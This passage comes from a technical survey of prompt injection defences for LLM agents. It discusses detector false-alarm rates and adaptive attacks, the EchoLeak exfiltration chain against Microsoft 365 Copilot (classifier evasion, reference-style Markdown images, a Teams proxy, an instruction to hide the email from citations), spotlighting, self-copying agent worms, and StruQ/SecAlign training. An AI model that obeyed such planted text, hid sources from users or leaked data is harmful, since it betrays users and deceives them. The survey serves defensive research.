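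### Injections that read like office notes

Many of the successful injections contained no threat and no attempt to override the user. One that got past Protect AI's detector was written as a note on company policy, requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain temporary file. Others described the email the attacker wanted sent as a routine confirmation that the agent had to send before it could see the full guest list.

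Companies circulate notes like these every day. Whether such a note is an attack depends on who wrote it, whether the policy exists and whether the user would want the agent to comply. A web firewall can look for code, but the detector can examine only the note's text, so if it blocks the forged note, it will also block the same note from the office manager.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same pattern in attacks on ChatGPT. The most effective ones now resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates people with a plausible story. In a 2025 example, an email about a company restructuring listed several ordinary chores and asked the assistant to look up an employee's details and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI compares detecting such a message to detecting a lie, often without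 the context needed to expose it.

Messages between agents make detection harder. The orchestrator's tasks are supposed to contain instructions, so a detector on that channel can't treat an instruction as a warning sign. One option is to show the detector the user's request and ask whether a message calls for anything else. Liu tried this with two general-purpose language models as judges. They caught between 54% and 78% of fixed injections in tool outputs at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best specialized detectors. In the invoice example, the email agent's actions match the orchestrator's message, so a judge would need to compare them with the employee's original words instead.

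### False alarms in a chain of messages

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, each false alarm interrupts the user's task, and a task involves *n* messages. If the errors are independent, the share of legitimate tasks interrupted is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| False positive rate | 5 messages | 20 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
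| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

A system that screens every tool output, task and report could easily screen 20 messages per job. To interrupt no more than 1% of such jobs, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per message.

Liu's measurements give a rough check on the formula. The 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 tool outputs, about 3.5 per task, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them. The formula predicts that about 70% of tasks would be interrupted, and the measured figure was 59.8%. The measured figure may be lower because false alarms cluster in the same tasks.

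Attacks are also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a day with 20 messages each, and two of the 20,000 messages contain an injection. A detector that catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will raise about 200 false alarms a day and catch one or two attacks. The employee who reviews the alarms will find that fewer than one in a hundred is real, and will probably start approving flagged messages without reading them.

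In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data from a deployed browser agent to collect about 1.1 million distinct pages that a classifier or a keyword rule had flagged. Three language models then voted on each page and judged that only 5.3% contained a real injection.

False alarms may be the easier of the two problems to fix. In Liu's tests, the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs from the AgentDojo benchmark and none of the 1,533 from τ-bench. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on the kind of text that agents receive, flagged 0% and 0.7% respectively. At a threshold allowing 1% false positives, it caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. But these were fixed attacks, and Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds.

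### Detectors from 2026 under adaptive attack

Chen and colleagues built a detector and then attacked it. They trained it on pairs of web pages that were identical except that one contained an injection, so that it could not rely on the topics or layouts attackers prefer. When used to protect an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, most of which came from real websites.

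Their adaptive attack then revised each injection up to 64 times, using feedback from the agent. It eventually succeeded on 93.6% of 1,024 tasks without the detector and 84.2% with it. The gap was wider after eight attempts, at 78.9% against 60.4%, so the detector mainly delayed successful attacks. The detector also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on tasks without an attack fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

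*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tests a detector that reads the model's internal activations at a single layer instead of the text. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught every plain injection. A gradient attack then found a string of tokens that lowered the detector's score while the model still followed the injection, and the detection rate fell to 48%. The same string hardly affected an ordinary text classifier, whose detection rate went from 62.5% to 60%.

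That last result gives some support to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which argues that several detectors relying on unrelated signals should be harder to evade than one stronger detector, since an attacker has to fool all of them at once. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past combinations of detectors too, but most of the detectors they tested were similar text classifiers. The string in the activation experiment was also tuned against only one detector, and an attacker who knew about both could tune a string against both. Whether detectors using unrelated signals would catch such an attack is still an open question.

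A defence can also lower the attack success rate while many attack methods still work. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study in which PIGuard reduced the success rate more than two other defences did but eliminated only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities.

### What detectors are good for

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most attackers do not run an 800-query search, and the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web were mostly crude. Chen and colleagues' detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large commercial models they tested as detectors. Blocking 94.5% of the injections already in circulation is well worth that price, provided that nobody relies on the detector to protect the payments list.

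A separate check can also catch injections that a capable model misses while working on a task. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to carry out tasks on pages with injections and, separately, to classify the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model labelled the page an attack when asked to classify it. However, large models also tend to flag harmless pages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged between 19% and 28% of them.

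The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of detector. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 with no detector, compared with 84.2% against the weaker model with one. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. After 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

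Newer models do much better. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that, in tests of agent safety, Claude Opus 5 had improved most over its predecessor in resistance to injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. But these results reflect the model's own resistance as much as any detector around it, and 15 attempts is few. Against Chen and colleagues' detector, the attack success rate was still rising between the 16th and 64th attempts.

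### A filter on the output

The most favourable result for any filter comes from Deep and colleagues, some of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells AI testing. They gave a chatbot three secrets, including an authentication token, and compared nine configurations, from no defence to every defence combined. The attacker was a program that messaged the chatbot directly. It sent ten messages per round, kept the five that revealed the most, and rewrote them for the next round.

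A combination of keyword rules and a language-model classifier on the incoming messages was the first defence to fail, in round 39. The defences that relied on the chatbot's own obedience lasted between 49 and 277 rounds. Only the two configurations that checked the chatbot's *replies* survived, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (That is the researchers' total, though the six runs of 5,000 attacks that they describe would make 30,000.)

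The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code that compare each reply with the chatbot's hidden instructions and block any reply containing a piece of them. An attacker cannot persuade it with any wording, because it does not interpret the text. Someone can also write down what it must detect, because that is a fixed text containing three secrets, not every possible wording of an attack.

The perfect score shows only that the filter stops exact copies, which one could have predicted from its code. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only when a reply contained an exact copy of a secret or of part of the instructions, which is almost the same test that the filter applies. A reply that spelled out the secret letter by letter, or encoded it, would have passed the filter and not counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge this gap.

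The researchers also tested all the other defences together, without the output filter. Each had failed badly alone, but together they allowed 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30, so no exact copy of a secret got out. This result supports combining imperfect defences more strongly than the researchers' own conclusion, which stresses the filter, suggests.

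In the invoice example, an output filter could stop the email agent from sending out a password, because no email should contain one. The payments list is harder to filter, because the legitimate summary for the accounts department also contains names and amounts. If the attacker wants the agent to delete a file or pay a false invoice, no secret has to leave the company, so the filter has nothing to detect.

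## EchoLeak: a classifier, a link filter and an allow-list fail in one product

Commercial products rarely rely on a detector alone. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, had a detector, a filter on the links in its answers, and an allow-list of sites its web page could load images from. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security got past all three with one email. They named the attack EchoLeak and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

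*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) match each step to a known class of web flaw, but they worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack.

The attacker wanted Copilot to put confidential text into the address of an image. When an employee's browser displayed Copilot's answer, it would try to load the image, and the request would carry the text to the attacker's server. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, which is why the researchers call this a *zero-click* attack.

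### An email addressed to a person

Microsoft's detector was a set of classifiers meant to stop injections before they reached Copilot's model. The researchers evaded it by writing the email as if its instructions were for the employee who received it, and by never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia describes this as easy, and it apparently didn't need automated searches like the ones Nasr and colleagues ran.

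A web application firewall depends on attacks looking different from legitimate traffic. That is roughly true of SQL injection, because people rarely type database commands into a form that asks for a supplier's name. But office email is full of instructions, so a malicious email can look like a legitimate one. Ravia calls detecting such an email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)" and adds that realistic training examples are scarce.

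The email also included a request that its recipient never refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot followed this request and omitted the email from its cited sources, so the employee could not tell that an outsider's text had shaped the answer.

### One long email, many topics

Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. When an employee asks a question, software searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. An outside attacker cannot question Copilot but can email the employee, and the email reaches the model if the search selects it.

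Ravia assumes that the search uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A short email has one point, so only questions near that point would retrieve it. A long email gets cut into pieces, each with its own point. The researchers first considered repeating one text with random characters changed, which a language model can still read. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the model's score for greeting cards and the philosophy of science.

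But they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not tell which changes would spread the copies well. Instead, they repeated the instructions under headings on subjects that staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot read the email while scanning the mailbox in the background. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack begins when the employee asks about a subject in the email, which fits Ravia's account better.

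The permission system worked as designed. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, which is the same check a website applies to a logged-in visitor. This check is sound only if the person with the permission also wrote the request. Here the employee wrote the question, but an outsider wrote the instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's input. Ravia calls this an *LLM scope violation*, and it makes Copilot another confused deputy. The attack also resembles second-order injection, because the email did nothing on arrival and became dangerous only when another component joined it to trusted text.

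Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot use internal sources by default and read outside email only when the user asks. They write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but in their table of defences, which they did not test, they mark the same measure as failing to stop the final leak. The first claim seems right, because an email that never reaches the model cannot instruct it. The proposal gives less protection when an employee asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the company's contract, because the model then has to read both together.

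### Two ways to write a link

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat page converts into formatted text. Markdown allows a link in either of these forms:

```
[annual report](ADDRESS)

[annual report][1]
[1]: ADDRESS
```

Both forms of link display the same clickable words. An address can include extra text after the website's name, and the server that receives the request can record all of it. Copilot's filter removed outside links written in the first form but did not recognize the second, so the researchers had Copilot write a link in the second form with the stolen text in the address.

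At that stage the employee still had to click the link. The filter had the same gap for images, whose Markdown syntax is almost the same as that for links, with an exclamation mark in front. Browsers load images without a click.

The filter sanitized Copilot's output using an allow-list of internal pages. The rule was sound, but the filter missed some links that the chat page recognized. The two programs parsed the same text differently, as in the firewall bypasses that Akhavani and colleagues found. Because Markdown has a grammar, a programmer can close this gap completely by converting the answer first and then checking every address in the result. Reddy and Gujral also suggest limiting Copilot to a small, approved subset of Markdown.

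Microsoft (2025) describes blocking the same kind of image leak after a report from another researcher, Johann Rehberger. It calls such a block *deterministic* because a fixed rule guarantees the result, whereas a classifier only makes an attack less likely to succeed. The guarantee covers only the cases that the rule's author thought of, and Copilot's link filter did not cover a standard way of writing a link.

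### An approved address that forwarded the request

The browser at first blocked the attacker's image because Copilot's page had a Content Security Policy that restricted images to an allow-list of domains. The list that Ravia prints has 29 distinct entries, 11 of which allow every subdomain of a Microsoft domain.

The researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, but it worked only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, required nothing from the employee. Copilot's answer could therefore include an image whose Teams address contained the attacker's address and the stolen text. The browser allowed the request because it went to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server then passed it on to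 the attacker.

Web developers call this *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to make a request for them. The allow-list relied on requests to approved domains ending there. Nine years earlier, Weichselbaum and colleagues had documented a similar weakness in allow-lists for scripts.

The fixes are again ordinary web security. Microsoft could remove the service's domain from the list or stop the service from fetching arbitrary addresses. Reddy and Gujral also propose a proxy that loads only images whose addresses the application has signed. This works only if the application does not sign addresses generated by the model, since otherwise it would sign the attacker's too.

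### Severity, repair and harm

The flaw's identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. GCVE (2025), a database that copies the catalogue, lists two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both rated the attack as easy, requiring no privileges and no action by the victim. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could reach beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some data as well as read it.

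Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a repair and said it took that long partly because the flaw was new. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips images and links of the second form from incoming text that originates outside, and reportedly lets customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

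EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victims. Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organizations at risk, but that there was no evidence of an attack on any customer. An employee would have noticed at most a broken image, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no attack occurred. Microsoft was better able to check, because the requests would have passed through its servers.

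The catalogue entry classes EchoLeak as a failure to neutralize "special elements" in text that another component will use. That description fits the link filter, which missed a particular arrangement of brackets, but not the email, which got past the classifier in plain English. A programmer can test whether a repaired filter catches every form of link that Markdown allows. Microsoft could train its classifier on Aim's email, but the next attacker would word the message differently.

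Microsoft says it does not count on blocking every injection and tries to design its products so that a successful one does no harm. Under this policy, the link filter and the allow-list matter more than the classifier. Willison's (2025) related "lethal trifecta" rule is that a system is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An assistant for office work needs the first and can hardly avoid the second, so the third is the most practical one to remove.

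A year later, Varonis got data out of Copilot by a similar route (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The browser loaded an image before Copilot's output filter had finished, and Bing's image-search service forwarded the request. The attack repeated only two of EchoLeak's three failures, because the hostile instructions came in a link that the victim clicked, and Varonis describes no classifier. Bing's domain was already on the allow-list that Ravia printed in 2025, so Microsoft had evidently closed the Teams route without closing every similar one. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) reports three more methods, together called ReLeak.

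### Allow-lists for what agents send out

Images are only one way to leak data. Microsoft's account also lists links that a user clicks, tools that send or publish data, and covert channels. In a covert channel, for example, an attacker who can observe whether an agent called a certain tool learns one bit of information from whether it did. Anthropic designed the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages with such leaks in mind, and the design impressed Willison, but he reports in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Ayush Paul found a hole in it in 2026.

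In the invoice example, the company could restrict the email agent to a list of approved recipients. Ordinary code would check each address, so the agent could not send the payments list to an unapproved one. The approved-recipient list would fail if an approved mailbox forwarded its mail to the attacker, just as the Teams service forwarded the image request. It would also not stop a false amount in the summary, because the summary would go to the accounts department as intended.

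Copilot was a single assistant, and its answers went straight to a web page where one filter could inspect them. Aim's instructions did not have to survive a summary by one agent and a task written by another, so EchoLeak does not show how often such an attack would get through a chain of agents. A chain may also have more places where data can leave. If the reader agent could load the images or links in an attachment, data could leave before the orchestrator received a report, and a list of approved email recipients would not stop it.

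## Marking untrusted text: the Prompt Infection experiment

Escaping has no effect on a request written in plain English, but a developer can change how untrusted text looks and tell the model what the change means. This is the closest equivalent to escaping that works on ordinary sentences. Researchers at Microsoft tested it on single models in 2024, and another team later tested it on messages between agents.

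### Three forms of spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls the method *spotlighting*. Ordinary software transforms the untrusted text before it reaches the model. The developer's instructions explain the transformation and forbid the model to obey anything in the transformed text. The table shows each form of spotlighting applied to a line from the invoice, along with the attack success rate when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized documents.

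| Form | What the model receives | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | `Pay by 30 May` | 50–60% |
| Delimiters | `<<Pay by 30 May>>` | About 30% |
| Datamarking | `Pay^by^30^May` | 3.1% |
| Encoding | `UGF5IGJ5IDMwIE1heQ==` | 0.0% |

Delimiters show only where the text starts and ends. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so each word has a mark beside it however long the document is. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a format such as base64, which large models can decode without help. Simply telling GPT-3.5 Turbo not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference.

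Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding reduced them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4, however, performed well on most tasks with encoded text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

The test was easy. All 1,000 documents contained variations on one attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword entirely replaced the summary. The invoice attack would have counted as a failure, because the email agent sends the requested summary and then sends a second email. However, Hines and colleagues report the same trends under a looser measure that counts any visible effect on the answer.

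They also considered an attacker who knows which form of marking is in use. They advise against delimiters because this attacker can type the closing delimiter and continue as if the developer were speaking. Datamarking that replaces spaces leaves no mark on a text without spaces. A simple cipher such as ROT13 can even help the attacker. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original, and the defence would turn an attack already written in ROT13 back into English.

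The proposed remedy for datamarking is to use a new random mark for each request and insert it at random positions. A mark of five characters drawn from a set of 30 has about 24 million possible values. Microsoft lists spotlighting as one of several preventive measures in its own defences and offers it to outside developers as part of Prompt Shields, its tool against injection.

### An injection that asks to be passed on

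In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) marked the text passed between agents. They built chains in which the first agent reads an email, PDF or web page and passes its output to agents with roles such as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer. All the agents ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 120 user instructions and paired them with documents containing planted text, which gave 360 combinations for three kinds of attack: scams, false content and links to malware. A fourth kind, data theft, used invented personal records.

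The planted text has four parts. One tells the agent to abandon its task, and another gives it a new job that depends on its role and tools. A third is a running note where agents add what they find. The last tells the agent to include the whole text in its output, so that the next agent receives it too.

In the data theft attack, the reader agent passes the planted text to an agent with access to the records, and that agent adds them to the note. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the note to the attacker. In the other attacks, the last agent leaves the planted text out of its answer, so the user sees only the scam or the link.

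For comparison, Lee and Tiwari used a simpler injection that asked the first agent to give the second an instruction but did not copy itself. When every agent could read the full message history, the self-copying version usually did better at scams, false content and malware, with a success rate 14% higher on GPT-4o and 209% higher on GPT-3.5. But the simpler version did about 8% better at data theft in chains of more than three agents, probably because each agent can make mistakes when copying a long text.

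Restricting each agent to part of the history lowered the self-copying attack's success by about 20%, because the attack ended if any agent failed to pass the text on. The simpler version rarely got past two agents under that restriction. The request in the invoice example travels further without any order to copy it, but only because the reader agent and the orchestrator happen to pass it on, the first by reporting it and the second by pasting the report.

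The self-copying attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5, because GPT-4o followed the attack's instructions more accurately when it didn't ignore them. When the attack failed on GPT-4o, it was usually because the model ignored it (66% of failures, against 9% for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy or did nothing useful. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind similarly report that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

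### The simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started with the planted text in place of its normal instructions. Each agent had its own memory store and retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them on a scale of 1 to 10.

GPT-4o rated the planted text 1.94 on average, and the text stopped spreading after three turns because other memories displaced it. With an added sentence asking for the highest rating, the text got a 10 from GPT-4o every time and reached every agent in a town of 10 after 4.7 turns on average, in a town of 20 after 6.3, and in a town of 50 after roughly 11.

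Lee and Tiwari conclude that spread becomes more efficient in larger populations, but any contagious process would look much the same, because the number of carriers multiplies from turn to turn. If it doubled each turn, a town five times as large would need only two or three more turns. The result about the memory system is more useful. Its designers had a model rate the importance of a text by reading it, so an attacker could ask for a high score in the text itself.

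### Labels, marks and sandwiches

The town had no defences, but Lee and Tiwari tested six on the chain. Their own, *LLM tagging*, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so the receiver can tell it did not come from the user. They combined these labels with older methods, including datamarking, *sandwiching* (placing the user's request around the other agent's message) and an instruction never to alter the user's request.

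| Defence | Attack success without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Datamarking | 0%, then 76% against an adjusted attack | 0% |
| Instruction | Higher than datamarking's 76% | 3% |
| Sandwiching | Nearly all attacks succeeded | 16% |

Labels alone cut the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Datamarking alone stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari joined the words of the planted text with underscores. They do not explain why the underscores worked, but if their software marked only spaces, it would have had none to mark. Hines and colleagues had described this weakness seven months earlier. Random marks at random positions would have removed it, but Lee and Tiwari used a fixed symbol.

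The 0% for datamarking with labels is hard to interpret because the paper never states whether the researchers tested the combinations against the adjusted attack. If they used the original one, the label may have contributed nothing, since datamarking alone had already stopped that attack. The chart shows 76% and 0% side by side, which suggests both come from the adjusted attack. Even then, the researchers had adjusted it to defeat the symbol and had not tried to defeat the label. They acknowledge that they wrote all their attacks by hand and that automatically generated ones can bypass such defences.

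The other two combinations are better evidence that labels help. Sandwiching stopped almost no attacks alone, but 84% of them when combined with labels. The two probably work better together because labels identify which message is the user's, and sandwiching tells the model to protect the user's request. A label alone doesn't tell the model to treat a message with suspicion. But these were fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew about the labels could have written text to suit them.

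Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching against an attacker who adapts. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. Contestants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One successful text presented the attacker's goal as a necessary first step, as did some of the texts that got past detectors. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent is still trying to fulfil that request.

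Nasr and colleagues describe the spotlighting they tested as special delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues had already advised against. They therefore didn't directly test random datamarking or encoding. Their result probably applies to both, because an instruction falsely presented as a prerequisite works without imitating any mark. In their tests, the same kinds of attack succeeded with or without the defences.

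### Why a mark is not an escape

A browser's parser never treats an escaped `<` as the start of a tag, and nothing an attacker writes nearby can change that. Putting a caret between words gives no such guarantee. The developer asks the model to treat the marked words as data, and the model usually does because its training made that response likely, but the attacker's text can make a different response more likely.

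The attacker can also use the same kind of signal as the developer. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's position in the text, or even a plain statement that it comes from the user, can change which role a model assigns to it. A random mark prevents outright forgery, much as a nonce does in a Content Security Policy. But a browser refuses to run a script without the right nonce, whereas a model may detect the right mark and still follow the sentence it is attached to.

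Encoding looks more like escaping, since the encoded text contains no English for the model to follow. But the model has to decode the text to summarize it, and decoding restores the planted request.

Marks also disappear when an agent rewrites a message. The reader agent receives a marked invoice and writes a new, unmarked report. Software can mark that report before it reaches the orchestrator, because a report is supposed to be data. It cannot do the same to the task that the orchestrator writes for the email agent. Marking the whole task would tell the email agent not to do its job, and marking only the pasted part requires a record of which sentences the orchestrator copied. A label naming the orchestrator as the task's sender would be accurate, but it would make the planted request look more legitimate.

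Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line. Engineers moved the control tones to frequencies that speech does not use. This stopped accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to generate the tones and made free long-distance calls. The lasting solution was sending control signals over a separate channel. Spotlighting resembles the move to new frequencies, and they concede that it is "not perfectly secure against interference". They saw no straightforward way to give existing models a separate channel, though others have since trained models to treat one part of their input as data.

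### Self-spreading text in 2026

Later studies have tested self-spreading text over longer chains and on software in everyday use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports updated figures for Morris II, a controlled experiment on old company emails in which planted text copied itself between email assistants. Over 20 handovers, the text both copied itself and carried out its task nearly 100% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate was 64% by the last handover.

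Text can spread between agents without being copied exactly. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) optimized text to survive summarizing and paraphrasing, and it spread over three handovers between different agent programs with no human action after the start. They also found that models obeyed text in the user's position much more often than text in the system prompt, although they have not published the rates. The planted request reaches the email agent in the user's position.

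In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs continuously and keeps its standing instructions in files. In 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, the planted text got into the victim's files, ran when the agent restarted and went out to another agent. Some chains reached five handovers, the most the researchers tested. Text that agents passed on in their own messages lasted three handovers on average, because each rewriting made it vaguer and less commanding.

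Zhang and colleagues then tested four of the models with written rules like those OpenClaw users recommend to each other. With general advice to be careful, the attack success rate fell from 65% to 55%. With an added rule that messages from others are data and never instructions, it was 53%, a further drop small enough to be due to chance. Explicitly forbidding changes to the agent's own files lowered it to 37%. When the rules failed, the model had typically read the rule and the planted text in the same file, given them equal weight and followed whichever was more specific.

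A sandbox reduced the attack's success rate to 0% with every model. It discards any changes the agent makes to its files, so a restart removes the planted text regardless of how the model responded to it. None of the 50 user backups and active deployments that the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the result about written rules. The researchers bred self-spreading texts by having a model repeatedly revise the most successful ones, then tested them on chains of agents whose conversations were wiped between meetings. Adding a short paragraph to an agent's instructions, warning about ideas that try to spread themselves, made the agent almost completely immune. The protection held even when the researchers bred new texts against it. Some warned agents also persuaded the agent that had contacted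 them to delete the text from its own files.

Differences between the attacks could explain this. Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning describes the one feature all their texts share, a request to be passed on, which a model can recognize whatever the subject. The AgentWorm texts looked like routine setup instructions, and the infected agent kept pressing for up to eight turns in each of three attempts. The warning would also do little against the invoice attack, because the planted request doesn't include an instruction to copy it.

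Telling agents that their messages came from a social network, which is a kind of source label, also reduced the spread considerably. It worked better than Lee and Tiwari's agent names, perhaps because it gives agents a reason to distrust the messages. Among the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely and usually warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for similar texts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts, but none had spread very successfully.

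Robots can pass on planted text without sending each other any messages. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated kitchen robots and had one GPT-4o-mini model choose all their actions in a single call. The input kept each robot's observations in a separate field. Planted text in the first robot's field still made the second misbehave in all five runs, but text in the second robot's field never affected the first. The researchers attribute the difference to order, since the model had already chosen the first robot's action when it reached the second robot's field.

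In a repeat of the experiment, giving each robot its own model call, without the other's observations, cut the second robot's misbehaviour from 60% of runs to none. But the robots still shared a memory. One reworded attack, which presented the harmful action as a way to protect the food the robots were handling, reached the second robot through that memory and made it take that action in one run out of five.

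## StruQ and its successors: training a model to treat one channel as data

Spotlighting uses the prompt to explain its marks to a model that has not been trained to respect them. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) added that training. They wanted applications to pass the instruction and the data as separate inputs, as in a prepared statement, and the model to follow only the instruction. Training a new language model for this would have cost millions of dollars, so they adapted existing ones.

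### How StruQ works

A program called the front end prepares each request before the model reads it, and the model has had special training in the format.

1. The front end joins the instruction and the data and puts a heading before each. The headings consist of *reserved tokens*, which exist for no other purpose. Older templates used ordinary text, such as three hash signs and the word "input", which an attacker can type as well.
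2. The front end deletes from the data any text that would turn into a reserved token, and repeats this until nothing changes. A single pass would not be enough, just as deleting `ab` from `aabb` leaves `ab`. It also deletes double hash signs, because imitation headings made with them sometimes fooled the model.
3. The researchers train the model on ordinary tasks, half of them unchanged. In a quarter, the data ends with an instruction copied from some other task. In the remaining quarter, it ends with a fake answer and then another instruction, both under imitation headings. The correct output always answers the real instruction and ignores the planted one.

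The stripping in step 2 is sanitizing in the web's sense. Whatever an attacker writes, the stripped data cannot contain a reserved token, and anyone can check this by reading a few lines of code. Stripping is cruder than escaping because it deletes characters instead of preserving them. A document that marks its section headings with double hash signs would lose the signs.

The training in step 3 carries no such guarantee, because the model still reads the instruction and the data as one sequence.

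Chen and colleagues tested two small models on 208 tasks, with an injection that told the model to print a particular word.

| Attack | Llama, before and after StruQ | Mistral, before and after StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| Fake answer under the real headings | 96%, 0% | 96%, 0% |
| Fake answer under near-copies of the headings | 96%, 1% | 96%, 1% |
| Injections refined by another language model | 97%, 9% | 100%, 36% |
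| Gradient attack | 97%, 58% | 99%, 56% |

The quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, but optimized attacks succeeded much more often. Chen and colleagues think this is because those attacks tailor the injection to the task. In 68% of the refined injections, the wording was closely related to the user's instruction, whereas the instructions planted in the training data came from unrelated tasks.

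Nasr and colleagues then attacked StruQ with reinforcement learning and succeeded in every case they tried. Most of their successful texts imitated a system message in ordinary words, without reserved tokens. The filter therefore worked as guaranteed, but the learned part of the defence failed. This is what we would expect from Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh a role marker.

### Showing the model the wrong answer too

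StruQ trains the model only on right answers. A language model can produce so many answers that making one likelier barely affects the rest, including the one the attacker wants. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on pairs of good and bad answers. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function for the task in the data. The data describes a test for prime numbers, but someone has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer is the function, and the bad answer is that dinosaurs are extinct.

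The training minimizes this quantity for each pair:

```
−log σ( β · [ log( π(good | x) / π₀(good | x) )
            − log( π(bad | x)  / π₀(bad | x) ) ] )
```

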